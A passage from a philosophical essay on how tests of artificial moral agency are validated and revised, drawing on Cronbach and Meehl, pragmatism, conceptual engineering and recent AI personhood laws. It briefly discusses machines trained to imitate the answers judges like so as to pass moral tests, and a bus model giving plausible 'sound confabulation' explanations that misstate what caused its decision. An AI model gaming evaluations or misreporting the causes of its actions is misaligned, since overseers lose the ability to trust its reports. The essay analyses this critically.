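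Even where people share a network, they may not test it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Tests of artificial moral agency are much newer than most of these measures, so there is little reason to expect them to be better validated.

### How the thermometer overruled the hand

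Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show that we can correct a test without already having a better one. The idea of temperature began with touch, because some things feel hotter than others. The height of a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of how hot something feels, but people noticed that the mercury generally rose when things felt hotter. If it hadn't, they would have had no reason to connect it with heat.

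The thermometer then proved better than touch in several ways. Different observers agreed about its readings. It also revealed regularities that touch had missed: samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises almost in a straight line with the mercury. Finally, physicists developed a theory of heat as the motion of particles too small to see, which also explained why the mercury expands. By then touch had become a minor and unreliable guide. A cellar can feel warm in January and cool in July, but if the thermometer shows it is colder in January, we believe the thermometer.

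No one ever had a perfect thermometer to check the others against. Each improvement relied on earlier measures that were good enough to start with, and on regularities that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of how hot things were. Cronbach and Meehl think something similar happened with intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Binet's test because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would suspect his study habits or the teachers' prejudices before they doubted the test.

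### What could play the part of the melting points

Our ordinary practice of holding people responsible plays the role for moral agency that touch plays for heat. It is fallible, since people sometimes blame objects such as printers, but we can use it to judge extreme cases confidently. Adults of sound mind are moral agents, and babies and spoons are not. A test that gave different results in these cases would be no more credible as a measure of agency than a liquid that shrank when everything felt hotter would be as a measure of heat.

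Observers also agreed on thermometer readings. Researchers can increase agreement between judges of moral agency by giving them clearer instructions, but agreement proves less in moral matters. If every judge on a panel is impressed by long words, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. Agreement about thermometer readings became important because the readings were also connected with melting points and gas pressures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

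Behaviour has some regularities of that kind. A researcher can check whether a model's score predicts what the model does in unfamiliar situations, whether its verdicts stay the same when the wording changes, and whether criticism changes its later conduct in cases the criticism didn't mention. These results depend much less on whether judges like the model's tone. If one test predicted them consistently better than another, researchers would have good reason to trust it over the other test, and perhaps over people's first impressions of a machine.

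Such regularities could considerably improve a test of moral competence, but wouldn't be enough for a test of agency. Physicists could explain why mercury rises with temperature, but there is no agreed theory of why passing a moral test should indicate moral agency. Functionalists and defenders of the standard view would give different accounts, and we can't settle which is right by predicting more behaviour, since both may expect the same behaviour.

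Calling something a moral agent implies that it can deserve blame, while measuring its temperature has no such implication. When a cellar feels warm but a thermometer shows that it isn't, we trust the thermometer. Most of us would be much slower to trust a test of moral agency if it classified one ordinary adult in ten as not a moral agent, even if it predicted everyone's conduct better than any other test. We might re-examine some of those adults, since courts already excuse people who couldn't understand what they were doing. But we would want to know what these adults lacked and why it should excuse them, and we couldn't learn that from the test's record of successful predictions.

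## Pragmatist accounts of revising the concept of a moral agent

People would resist a test that reclassified one adult in ten as not being a moral agent, because moral agency affects how others treat a person. Neighbours, for example, would stop blaming those adults for what they did and might stop trusting them with a spare key. Pragmatists think such consequences give a concept its meaning. They also tend to think that people may change a concept when it stops helping them.

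### What difference the label makes

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, published a rule for clarifying ideas in 1878. Legg, in *Concepts in Pragmatism*, explains it with the example of copper. Someone who can point to a bowl and say "This is copper" has some grasp of the concept. Someone who has read that copper is the element with atomic number 29 can also define it, perhaps without knowing what an atomic number is. Peirce wanted people to work out what to expect if the bowl is copper, such as that it will conduct electricity and make a mellow sound when struck. His rule is to consider which effects we think a thing has that could conceivably matter in practice. He adds that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object".

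Suppose a landlord's chatbot promises a tenant that nobody will evict her before June, but the bailiffs come in April. Whether the chatbot is a moral agent could matter in at least four ways.

| | If the chatbot is a moral agent | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Rosa can reasonably resent it and expect an apology | She can complain about it, as she would about a broken boiler |
| Trust | It let her down by breaking its word | It was unreliable, like an old timetable |
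| Duties | It ought to have kept its promise, and Rosa may have duties to it | Only the people behind it had duties to her |
| Liability | The landlord may try to shift some of the blame to it | The landlord and the developer are the obvious people to sue |

The duties may be the most surprising of these. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that if we choose to deal with machines as agents, and can explain their behaviour by their reasons, we are rationally committed to regarding them as agents. We would then owe them whatever we owe any agent. The change in liability is less certain than the table may suggest, because employers are often liable for what their employees do, even though employees are moral agents.

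Peirce's rule concerns the effects of copper, not the effects of *calling* something copper. Labelling a wooden bowl "copper" won't make it conduct electricity. Similarly, if people began to call the chatbot a moral agent, Rosa might start to expect apologies from it, but whether those apologies were worth having would depend on the chatbot itself.

The maxim can also end some disputes. Legg retells William James's story of a picnic at which people ran round a tree while a squirrel kept to the other side of the trunk. They argued about whether the runner went round the squirrel. James pointed out that the runner was north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but never behind it. The dispute ended once the party agreed whether "going round" meant passing through those compass positions or passing behind the squirrel.

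Some of the dispute about machines may be like this. Floridi and Sanders call some programs moral agents and Johnson doesn't, but none of them thinks that we should blame a program. They could all agree on what an engineer repairing Rosa's chatbot should do. But they would still disagree about what moral agency requires, and James's method can't settle whether anything without beliefs or feelings could deserve Rosa's resentment.

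According to Legg, Peirce identified concepts with habits, which other speakers train and correct. The concept of heat, for example, includes the habit of keeping one's hand out of the fire. The concept of a moral agent would then include the habits of asking people why they did something, waiting for an answer, and staying annoyed if the answer is poor. If Peirce was right, publishing a new definition will do little by itself to change the concept.

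### Definitions that evidence can't refute

In 1923 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained how we can hold a definition independently of experience and still have good reason to replace it. He thought of definitions as rules we set before we investigate. If we define a moral agent as anything that passes the cMTT, no experiment can prove the definition false, because it determines what counts as a moral agent in any experiment. But the definition may turn out to be inconvenient or useless, and then we are free to drop it.

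One of Lewis's examples was Einstein's definition of simultaneity, which had also impressed Bridgman. Physicists would have had reason to abandon that definition if it had made their account of the world needlessly complicated. Similarly, someone who adopted the cMTT as a definition and then learned that GPT-4 had passed a version of it wouldn't have to admit to a false belief about moral agents. They could say that the definition now covered something nobody knew how to blame, and that they needed a better one.

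However, a definition can serve one person well and another badly. Physicists mostly want the same things from a definition of simultaneity, but landlords and tenants may want different things from a definition of a moral agent. Rosa's landlord, for example, might prefer a definition that made the chatbot responsible for its own promises. Santarelli (2024), in *Improving concepts, reshaping values*, reports that the philosopher Cheryl Misak, whose account of concepts draws on Lewis, holds that our practices can change a concept so that it fits better with both the world and our values. This view leaves open what to do when people's values conflict.

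### Dewey and the moral agency of technology

John Dewey, another early pragmatist, thought of concepts as tools of inquiry. He held that people begin an inquiry in a confused situation and try to turn it into one they understand well enough to deal with. Their aims may change along the way, so Dewey called each aim an "end-in-view". *A Pragmatic Approach to Settling the Debate on the Moral Agency of Technology* (Mesfin, 2024) gives the example of an architect's plan. The architect is trying to produce the plan, but it is also a means of building the house, and a sensible architect will alter it if the ground turns out to be waterlogged.

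Mesfin argues that philosophers who deny moral agency to technology treat it as a mere means, while those who ascribe agency to it place it among ends. Since Dewey rejected any sharp division between means and ends, Mesfin thinks both sides are mistaken. In Mesfin's view, no single criterion, such as will or freedom, is enough to decide whether an artefact has moral agency, and we should examine the whole situation, including the people involved, the tool, the problem and the proposed solution.

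This doesn't seem to be what divides the two sides. A plumber is a means of getting a dry kitchen and is also a moral agent, so being a means doesn't prevent something from being an agent. Johnson's argument is that computers lack the right internal states, and it would still hold if everyone accepted Dewey's account of means and ends. Considering the whole situation is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether something is a moral agent. Rosa's lawyer could study the tenancy agreement, the chatbot's instructions and the landlord's past conduct, and still not know whether the chatbot was one.

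Dewey's idea is more helpful when applied to tests. Suppose a housing regulator devises a test to find out which chatbots it can trust to make promises to tenants, then discovers that the highest scorers avoid making any promises. The regulator has learned that its test needs revising, but it may also realise that it wants chatbots to give tenants the firm answers they need as well as to avoid breaking promises.

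### How revising a concept can change people's values

Santarelli develops this side of Dewey's thought. He argues that values prompt people to revise concepts, but that using the revised concepts can also change the values. His main example is the definition of women that Sally Haslanger proposed in 2000 to help fight social injustice. She defined women as people who occupy a subordinate social position because of real or imagined bodily features that others take as evidence of a female role in reproduction.

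Santarelli imagines adopting this definition and going to a family Christmas lunch. He notices that people interrupt his sister more often than his brother. They also give less weight to his mother's political opinions than to his father's, although her degree is in political studies and his is in chemistry. Until then he might have thought of social justice as a matter for laws and public institutions. Now he is applying the idea to how his family treat each other, and has to decide whether to widen his understanding of justice or keep it unchanged.

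Something similar could happen to the housing regulator, though Santarelli doesn't discuss machines. Suppose the regulator values accountability, meaning that there should always be somebody to punish. It decides to count as a moral agent anything that can explain a decision and reverse it when a tenant shows that it was wrong. Its officials then find that staff at the landlord's call centre have to read from a script and can't reverse anything. The officials still consider the staff moral agents, so they have to change the definition. But they may also realise that having somebody to punish is little use to a tenant if nobody she can reach can correct a mistake, which would give them a richer idea of accountability than they started with.

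Revising a concept is risky if the revision also changes the values by which people judge it. Chatbots are good at apologising, so if people got used to treating them as moral agents, they might come to think of accountability as receiving a prompt apology, and conclude that making chatbots moral agents had been a success. The man at the Christmas lunch has some protection against this mistake, because he notices the conflict with his old idea of justice and thinks about it. Santarelli allows that people can also adopt a new meaning spontaneously. They may then never ask whether the old one was better.

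### Asking how to treat machines

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the dispute between functionalists and defenders of the standard view is conceptually confused and has had little practical effect. They recommend that philosophers stop asking what conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent, and ask instead whether, how and how far to include machines in practices that normally assume every participant is a moral agent. *Artificial Systems* (2023) similarly holds that agency isn't something "out there" to discover, and that we should concentrate on how we ought to integrate artificial systems into our lives.

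This approach allows pragmatists to treat different practices separately. Rosa's landlord could require the chatbot to give reasons for its decisions and let tenants challenge them, without allowing anyone to sue the chatbot or expecting it to feel guilty. He could try this for six months and count the mistaken evictions it prevented. Nobody would first have to find out whether the chatbot had beliefs and desires.

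But when the practice is blame, we still have to ask what the thing being blamed is like, because whether we *ought* to blame it depends partly on whether it can deserve blame. Suppose tenants feel much calmer after blaming a chatbot. This is a benefit, but they might also feel calmer after blaming an innocent neighbour, and that wouldn't justify doing it.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) examines a "mechanistic" view of agency, in which being an agent depends mainly on the actions something can take in the world. It argues that even on this view, something is a moral agent if and only if people can hold it responsible, and that AI systems don't meet this condition.

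Behdadi and Munthe could reply that we need to answer only as much of the theoretical question as a particular practice requires. This is a good reason to begin with the practice. If the landlord only wants the chatbot to explain its decisions, he needs to know whether its explanations are accurate, but not whether it is conscious. Its consciousness matters much more if somebody proposes to punish it.

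### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers now use the term "conceptual engineering" for deliberately assessing and redesigning concepts. They ask what people want to use a concept for, and may propose a new one, alter an old one or get rid of it. For a concept like "moral agent", they have to say when it applies and what follows when it does. If a regulator decides that some chatbots are moral agents, landlords who use them will want to know whether they may still reset, copy or delete them.

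Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler applied this method to responsibility in 2022. When an intelligent system causes harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. Himmelreich and Köhler argue that disputes about such gaps are partly about the concept of responsibility, and that we should choose between versions of that concept by asking why it matters to us. For example, if it matters because injured people need compensation, we might choose a version that makes developers pay even when they aren't at fault. If it matters because wrongdoers deserve reproach, that version won't close the gap, since the developers have done nothing to deserve reproach.

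Conceptual engineers usually say they want to *improve* concepts. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that when new technology causes problems for a concept, the aim is more often to *adapt* it. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could indefinitely keep some patients breathing who had no significant brain activity. Doctors and families didn't know whether to call these patients dead or alive, or whether surgeons could take their organs. The concept of brain death, along with new rules for treating such patients, resolved much of this uncertainty. It was an improvement on the confusion that ventilators had caused, but medicine had not needed it before then.

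Hopster and Löhr call a case like this, in which people lack a suitable concept, a conceptual gap. They call it a conceptual overlap when two existing concepts both seem to fit, as "agent" and "object" may for an AI system. They also describe conceptual misalignment, in which people use a concept in a way that conflicts with their goals or values. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* warns that people may disagree about which kind of problem they have. Someone who thinks Rosa's chatbot is neither an agent nor an ordinary object will see a gap where others see an overlap.

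Hopster and Löhr's example of misalignment concerns language models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and warned about "ever more powerful digital minds". The DAIR Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, replied that such language wrongly attributes agency to the systems when their builders should be accountable. Hopster and Löhr describe the appropriate response as preserving a human-centred concept of agency, so adaptation can mean defending a concept against change.

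Keeping the old concept wouldn't be enough to hold developers accountable. If Rosa's chatbot isn't an agent, and nobody could have foreseen what it would do, there may still be a responsibility gap. Extending the concept wouldn't excuse the developers either, if Wallach and Allen are right that one agent's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. A law could make developers liable under either definition. The choice of word would matter more if people became more lenient towards a company once they thought of its product as an agent. Hopster and Löhr describe critics who have this concern, which is plausible, but give no evidence that it has happened.

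### Turing and the changing use of words

Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Turing was engaged in a similar project. Turing refused to let an opinion poll settle whether machines can think. Miłkowski suggests this was because the way people use a word doesn't show how they ought to use it, and may not even show what they believe. People still say the sun sets without thinking it goes round the Earth. In Miłkowski's view, Turing wanted to replace the idea of thinking with a sharper notion of intelligence that could apply to machines. Readers who can imagine a machine passing his test have already begun to accept this change.

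Turing also expected people to speak of machines thinking by the end of the century, but predicting that usage will change doesn't justify the change. If a poll couldn't settle in 1950 whether machines can think, it couldn't in 2000 either.

Usage can change without anyone settling the philosophical question, as it has with the word "agent". IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, observes that people increasingly describe machines as conversational agents, autonomous agents and decision-making agents. AI researchers often use the term without implying that the machine has serious moral responsibility, whereas philosophers typically think of agents as members of moral and political communities. Public discussion often switches between the two meanings. Rosa's landlord may have bought his chatbot from a company that advertises it as an agent, but the advertisement is no evidence that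 the chatbot can deserve blame.

Usage might also change in the opposite direction. Miłkowski notes that people often stop thinking of a machine as intelligent once they are familiar with it, and cites the saying that AI "is whatever hasn't been done yet". People might likewise stop thinking of familiar machines as moral agents. Rosa may feel betrayed by the first chatbot that breaks a promise to her and only irritated by the tenth, even if they all work the same way.

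### The case against extending the concept

In her 2026 article *Should we speak of machine agency?: A case against conceptual extension*, the philosopher Eloïse Soulier opposes extending the concept of agency to machines. According to her Weizenbaum Institute profile, she studies how our conceptual choices shape the realities we live in, including digital ones. If they do, calling a chatbot an agent may change how people treat it and its makers, even if the speaker only wanted a convenient word.

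Opponents of extending the concept can also argue that a machine couldn't have agency on its own. People are moral agents partly because they take part in a system in which they answer to one another. Letting a chatbot work with less supervision doesn't bring it into that system, and may make it harder for anyone to answer for what it does.

Supporters of extending the concept of a moral agent to machines also need to show some benefit, which is difficult with present machines. For example, the investigators whom Floridi and Sanders want to help could call a program "the source of the harm" without calling it a moral agent.

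Sparrow raises the more fundamental difficulty that we may not be free to choose what a concept requires. He ties the concept of a person to responses such as grief and remorse. In his essay on whether machines can be people, he adds that we need to be able to tell whether somebody is serious or joking when they make a claim about a person's death, which involves their tone of voice and facial expression. A philosopher can say in a seminar that a machine is a person, and everyone may seem to understand, but Sparrow asks what it would take to say so seriously in the middle of a real dilemma.

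He is discussing moral patients, but moral agency is similarly connected to resentment, apology and forgiveness. Rosa could say "I forgive the chatbot" as a joke, but it is harder to imagine her meaning it unless she also thought that the chatbot regretted what it had done or at least understood that it had wronged her.

One objection is that prejudice might stop us from taking machines seriously, as it often has with other human beings. Sparrow answers that people's responses may be wrong, so a machine's moral standing doesn't depend on whether they actually recognise it. But he claims that arguments about machines have to use the concepts we have, and that we can't detach those concepts from the conditions in which they make sense. He doesn't settle whether there could be machines with a moral standing that we could never recognise.

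This is a strong argument against changing a concept simply by announcing a new definition, and a pragmatist who regards concepts as habits could accept it. It is less persuasive against a gradual change in which people's practices alter along with their words. Santarelli discusses the concept of a family, which some people restrict to a heterosexual couple and their biological children. When other people began to call same-sex couples and their children families, those households were already eating together and raising children, so the word had something to apply to. Sparrow could reply that people and machines do not yet have a comparable shared life, and that if they did, we would still have to ask whether it was appropriate.

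### Whether revision changes the subject

A philosopher who redefines "moral agent" and then concludes that machines can be moral agents seems to have changed the subject. Turing anticipated this complaint. Miłkowski notes that Turing accepted he couldn't entirely abandon the original question of whether machines can think, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate. Defenders of conceptual engineering answer that people can discuss the same topic without using exactly the same concept.

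That answer is plausible, but it requires a way to tell when the topic has changed. One possible test is whether the old and new concepts serve the same function. Santarelli borrows an example from Haslanger in which a man called Albert accepts only traditional families. Santarelli adds Mario, who shows Albert that same-sex couples can organise domestic life just as well. Albert may agree and still deny that they are *true* families, because he has different moral values. Even so, he and Mario are discussing the same topic, since they agree about what families do.

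An important use of the concept of a moral agent is to identify those whom we can ask to justify their conduct, and blame if they have no good justification. Floridi and Sanders's definition serves only part of this purpose, because it could help Rosa identify the source of the harm but not decide whom to blame. Using the cMTT as a definition changes the subject further, because it could exclude a thief, whom we do blame. A definition that requires a machine to explain its conduct and respond to criticism serves more of the original purpose, although Véliz would say it omits the capacity to care.

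Changing the subject isn't always a mistake. It may be more useful to know whether a chatbot keeps its promises than whether it is a moral agent. The mistake is to use the new concept and then draw a conclusion that depends on the old one, as in this argument:

1. Anything that passes the cMTT is a moral agent.
2. Rosa's chatbot passes the cMTT.
3. A moral agent that breaks a promise without an excuse deserves blame.
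4. The chatbot broke a promise without an excuse.
5. Therefore, the chatbot deserves blame.

The first premise is true by definition if we adopt the revised concept, but the third is plausible only because of what "moral agent" ordinarily means. Someone who accepts the new definition can reject the third premise, but then they can't infer anything about blame from calling the chatbot a moral agent. If they keep the third premise, they have to show that anything that passes the cMTT can deserve blame, and they can't do that by definition.

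A new term would avoid this confusion. Hopster and Löhr point out that introducing the term "brain death" let people keep using "life" and "death" much as before. Brey's term "moral factor" could similarly let people describe machines while using "moral agent" much as before. But a new term has no established consequences. If a court accepts that the chatbot was a moral factor in Rosa's eviction, it must still decide who should pay for her hotel.

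## When a change to the test is justified

A test of moral agency can stop working even if the ordinary meaning of "moral agent" stays the same. An exam board that replaces a French paper because pupils have seen it in advance hasn't changed what it means to know French. But the board might also replace a paper because pupils at a rich school failed it, and the two decisions could look much the same to an outsider. Anyone who revises a test of moral agency therefore has to show that they are doing so because the test no longer works, not because they dislike its results.

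### Reasons to keep a test fixed

A fixed test makes results comparable. Suppose a hospital's machine passed in 2026 and its replacement fails in 2028. If somebody made the questions harder in between, the hospital can't tell whether the replacement is worse.

A fixed test is also harder to manipulate. Suppose a care robot passes nine parts of a test and fails the tenth, which is about telling patients the truth. Its manufacturer may then argue that truthfulness isn't part of moral agency. Another manufacturer may want its robot to fail, because it fears that people will start to ask what they owe the robot. If nobody can change the test after seeing the results, neither company can do much to get the result it wants.

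Courts and businesses also want to know before an accident who will have to pay for it. Several American states have tried to provide this certainty by deciding the status of AI systems by law instead of setting a test for it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

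Ohio's H.B. 469, still pending in June 2026, would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Landymore reports in *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage* that the bill's sponsor wants to prohibit computer systems "from ever being human in their agency", however well they come to imitate people. Under that wording, no later evidence could change their status.

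Fixing the answer can still leave uncertainty if the wording is vague. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to a similar bill before Missouri senators because its unclear definitions could invite litigation.

These laws also concern legal personhood, which is a different status from moral agency. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about whether companies, which are legal persons too, are moral agents. The laws set no test for a machine to pass or fail, so they aren't an example of an officially adopted test of moral agency. It is harder to establish whether any court, developer or legislature has adopted one, since such a test could easily exist without coming up in a debate about personhood.

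### Reasons to allow changes

Testers sometimes know that a test is wrong. The MTT can fail a machine for being too honest, which is why its inventors also proposed the cMTT. If a faulty test has the same error for every machine, keeping it allows testers to compare machines, but each score is still wrong. The error in a moral test may instead be larger for a smooth talker than for a blunt one, and then the comparisons are unreliable too.

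New kinds of machine can also raise questions that nobody considered when writing the test. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that a sharp line between agents and everything else makes such machines harder to assess. One of their examples is anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure on a wheel faster than a driver can notice, so it would be unfair to hold the driver responsible for each adjustment. A self-driving car decides much more. It may do well on a motorway but badly in a city, where it has to know, for example, that people in Lisbon may expect a car to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, while people in San Francisco might be alarmed.

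After a self-driving car crashes, investigators need to know which decisions the car made, even if nobody would blame it. Knowing only whether the car is an agent won't help them much. Symons and Abumusab recommend studying different kinds and degrees of agency, but they take no position on whether *moral* agency needs a threshold. It might need one for some purposes, since a court can reduce a sentence by degrees but has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to try a defendant.

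### What a wrong result costs

A test gives a false pass when it wrongly counts something as a moral agent. Legislators worry most that companies will then use the machine as an excuse. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, gave the example of a company that blames a car crash on the car's AI, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues), a survey of the arguments for and against building such machines, similarly warns that they could become moral "scapegoats". It suggests that special liability insurance or rules on corporate responsibility might prevent this.

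A law can reduce this cost without settling what the machine is. Missouri's bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI system causes. Under that rule, the company that owned the car would pay whether or not the car had passed a test. But a pensioner would also be responsible if a design fault made their newly bought care robot scald a visitor.

A false fail occurs when a real moral agent fails the test. People would then treat it as a tool. They might blame a programmer for the agent's decision, ignore a sincere apology, or delete something to which they had duties. These harms seem remote with present machines, but they would be serious if such a machine existed, and the people who made the mistake might never find out.

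Somebody who has to decide how to treat a machine can weigh the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is a moral agent, *C*ₚ the cost of wrongly treating it as one, and *C*_f the cost of wrongly refusing to. Treating it as a moral agent has the lower expected cost only if

*p* > *C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *C*_f).

*p* must be above 50 per cent if a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, and above 80 per cent if a false pass is four times as bad. How bad each error is also depends on the practice. Asking a machine for its reasons does little harm if the machine turns out not to be an agent, so a fairly low probability might justify it. Letting the machine take some of the blame for a death would require a much higher probability.

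### How imitation can spoil a test

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 machines are moral agents, and that a test passes 90 per cent of the agents and 5 per cent of the other machines. Then 90 agents and 45 other machines pass. A machine that passes therefore has a 67 per cent chance of being an agent, up from 10 per cent before it took the test.

Developers then start training their machines on the kind of answers that judges like, and 80 per cent of the machines that aren't agents, 720 in all, now pass along with 90 agents. A machine that passes now has an 11 per cent probability of being an agent, hardly higher than before the test. "Moral agent" still means what it did, and the same 100 machines are agents, but a pass is now almost worthless as evidence.

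(A failure still carries some information. Only 10 of the 190 machines that fail are agents, or about 5 per cent.)

The testers could respond with a harder test that uses unfamiliar cases. Perhaps 70 per cent of the agents would pass it, and 10 per cent of the others. A pass would then raise the probability of agency to 44 per cent. The new test is better evidence than the spoiled one, but it wrongly fails 30 agents where the old one failed 10. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to fail an agent compared with passing a non-agent.

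Alternatively, people could change the concept. Suppose they decide that a moral agent doesn't need feelings, and that 200 of the machines they had excluded therefore qualify. If 160 of those 200 pass the spoiled test, the chance that a passing machine is a moral agent rises to 31 per cent.

| | Agents that pass | Others that pass | Chance that a machine that passes is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
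| Original test | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |
| Same test after imitation | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 11% |
| Harder test | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% |
| Spoiled test, wider concept | 250 of 300 | 560 of 700 | 31% |

The probability in the last row is nearly three times the 11 per cent in the second, although nobody has asked a machine any new questions. Widening the concept may be right if Semler's arguments about consciousness succeed, but it requires arguments of that kind. A developer who presented the higher figure as progress in its machines would mislead people.

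These numbers are all invented. Real testers couldn't count the agents and would see only the overall pass rate, which rises from 13.5 to 81 per cent when the imitators arrive. The pass rate would rise by the same amount if the test still worked as well as ever and 89 per cent of the machines had become moral agents. Testers therefore couldn't tell from the pass rate alone whether the machines had learned to be moral or only to imitate moral agents.

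Testers could make some progress by building a few imitators simple enough that nobody would take them for moral agents. If most of these passed too, the sceptic would have a good case for a new test.

### Looser criteria for language models

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that some of the older criteria for artificial moral agents have become too strict, or at least unsuitable, whereas sceptics usually want a stricter test. These criteria include full transparency, explainability, predictability, ethical consistency and accountability. Designers could hope to meet them when machines followed explicit rules. Language models don't work that way, so Brophy regards the old criteria as obsolete for them.

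He proposes ten replacements, which concern what a system does. Its conduct should fit widely accepted moral principles, respond to the context and express consistent values. It should acknowledge reasonable moral disagreement, resist manipulation, accept correction, and give people some useful insight into its decisions. It should also be trustworthy, work without constant supervision, and have enough "moral imagination" to deal with new situations and criticise bad norms.

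Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary driverless bus controlled by a language model. When a passenger in a wheelchair wants to board, no rule could set the right number of extra seconds to allow at every busy junction and on every snowy day. Asking the bus to respond to the situation is more sensible than demanding that its behaviour be exactly predictable.

Brophy's case for dropping full transparency is weaker. In another scenario, the bus's brakes fail and it must hit either five students or a woman with an infant. Afterwards it might explain that it detected five people on one side and two on the other, and prioritised minimising casualties. Brophy calls such an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it justifies the decision well without necessarily reporting what caused it. He thinks such explanations help people trust and debug the system. But suppose the bus swerved because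 low sun had dazzled a camera. The explanation would still justify the decision equally well, but engineers who relied on it would not fix the camera.

Brophy points out that people also tend to make up their reasons afterwards, which is a fair warning against expecting too much of machines. Still, an accident investigator looks beyond a driver's own account, and it is not obvious why she should do less when the bus generates the explanation.

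Showing that a new machine can't meet an old requirement isn't enough to justify changing the test. If somebody invented a lift whose cables were hidden from inspectors, we would expect the builder to find another way of showing that the cables were sound. Brophy suggests some other ways of testing a machine, such as expert panels, deliberate attacks on the system, and measurements of how quickly its behaviour improves after correction. He admits that these methods are at an early stage, and his ten criteria have no pass marks. He also reports that ChatGPT-4o handled the bus scenarios impressively, but it was describing what a bus should do, which is easier than driving one.

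Some of his demands are stricter than the old ones. Ideally, a model trained on writing from the slave-owning American South would still see that Huckleberry Finn was right to help Jim escape. It should also accept correction from humans. These demands can conflict. If the model's operators were slave owners, they would see its support for Huck as a fault and retrain it.

Even so, Brophy isn't lowering the standard for moral agency. He assumes that language models only simulate moral agency, and he sets aside the question of who is to blame for what they do. On his view, a bus could meet all ten criteria and be fit to carry passengers without being a moral agent.

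Brophy revises the concept of moral competence. He thinks the usual concept puts too much weight on understanding and intention, and he fears that such a strict standard would exclude useful machines, so he redefines competence as reliable behaviour. A year later, Haas and colleagues made almost the opposite choice. They require that a system behave well *because of* the morally relevant considerations, since they fear that a looser standard would admit systems that only imitate competence. Both were responding to opaque models that can talk persuasively about morality. What Brophy calls competence is closer to what Haas and colleagues call performance.

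A good record may be enough for a bus on a route it has driven ten thousand times. The stricter demand matters more when circumstances change. For example, if every slow passenger in its tests used a wheelchair, a bus might have learned to wait only when it detects one. It would have a perfect record until it failed to wait for a man on crutches.

### Moving the goalposts

Tightening a standard after machines have met it invites the charge of moving the goalposts. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer's friend claims that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike in intelligence, and that we shift the standard each time AI improves. Benanti, in *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox*, uses the term "paradox of moving milestones" for our growing reluctance to accept our own measures as proof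 as machines do better on them. A critic could make the same charge about moral agency, saying that philosophers proposed a test, a machine passed one version of it, and researchers then announced that competence was what really mattered.

Sometimes, though, people only discover what they care about when a machine comes close to having it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares this to a false summit, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees that the mountain continues. A student in the writer's seminar had close friends they knew only through text. When the student compared these friendships with AI companionship, they realised they had always assumed the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. They had no reason to mention this before, because any human friend could in principle turn up. Similarly, we may never have required someone who explains a moral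 principle well to also recognise a new case of it, because people who can do one can usually do the other.

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to distinguish false summits from moved goalposts. Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely abandon a theory when a prediction fails. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and change some other assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune.

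According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos called a series of changes to a theory progressive if each new version predicts something new and surprising, and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought Marxism had degenerated. It had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and Marxists found an explanation after it happened in Russia instead.

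Suppose a model passes the MTT and a sceptic says it did so by repeating familiar verdicts. If that explanation is right, the model will do much worse when testers change the details of the cases, and people will not. If 85 per cent of adults pass the altered test and the model fails it badly, the result supports the sceptic's explanation. If the model does as well as the adults, the sceptic should drop the explanation. Someone who replies that the model must also be imitating the ability to handle altered cases, but cannot say what result would show otherwise, is in much the same position as Lakatos's Marxists.

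The main example in *Summits and Goalposts* is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. When models approached human scores on one version, the designers published another that tested different abilities. The essay defends this as progressive because each version states in advance what success would look like. That is better than inventing an objection after a model has succeeded. But designers can always find something that current models do badly, so predicting that those models will fail the next test isn't very impressive. A prediction about something the designers hadn't looked at would be more impressive, for instance that the models with the lowest scores on a new moral test would be the most likely to deceive customers.

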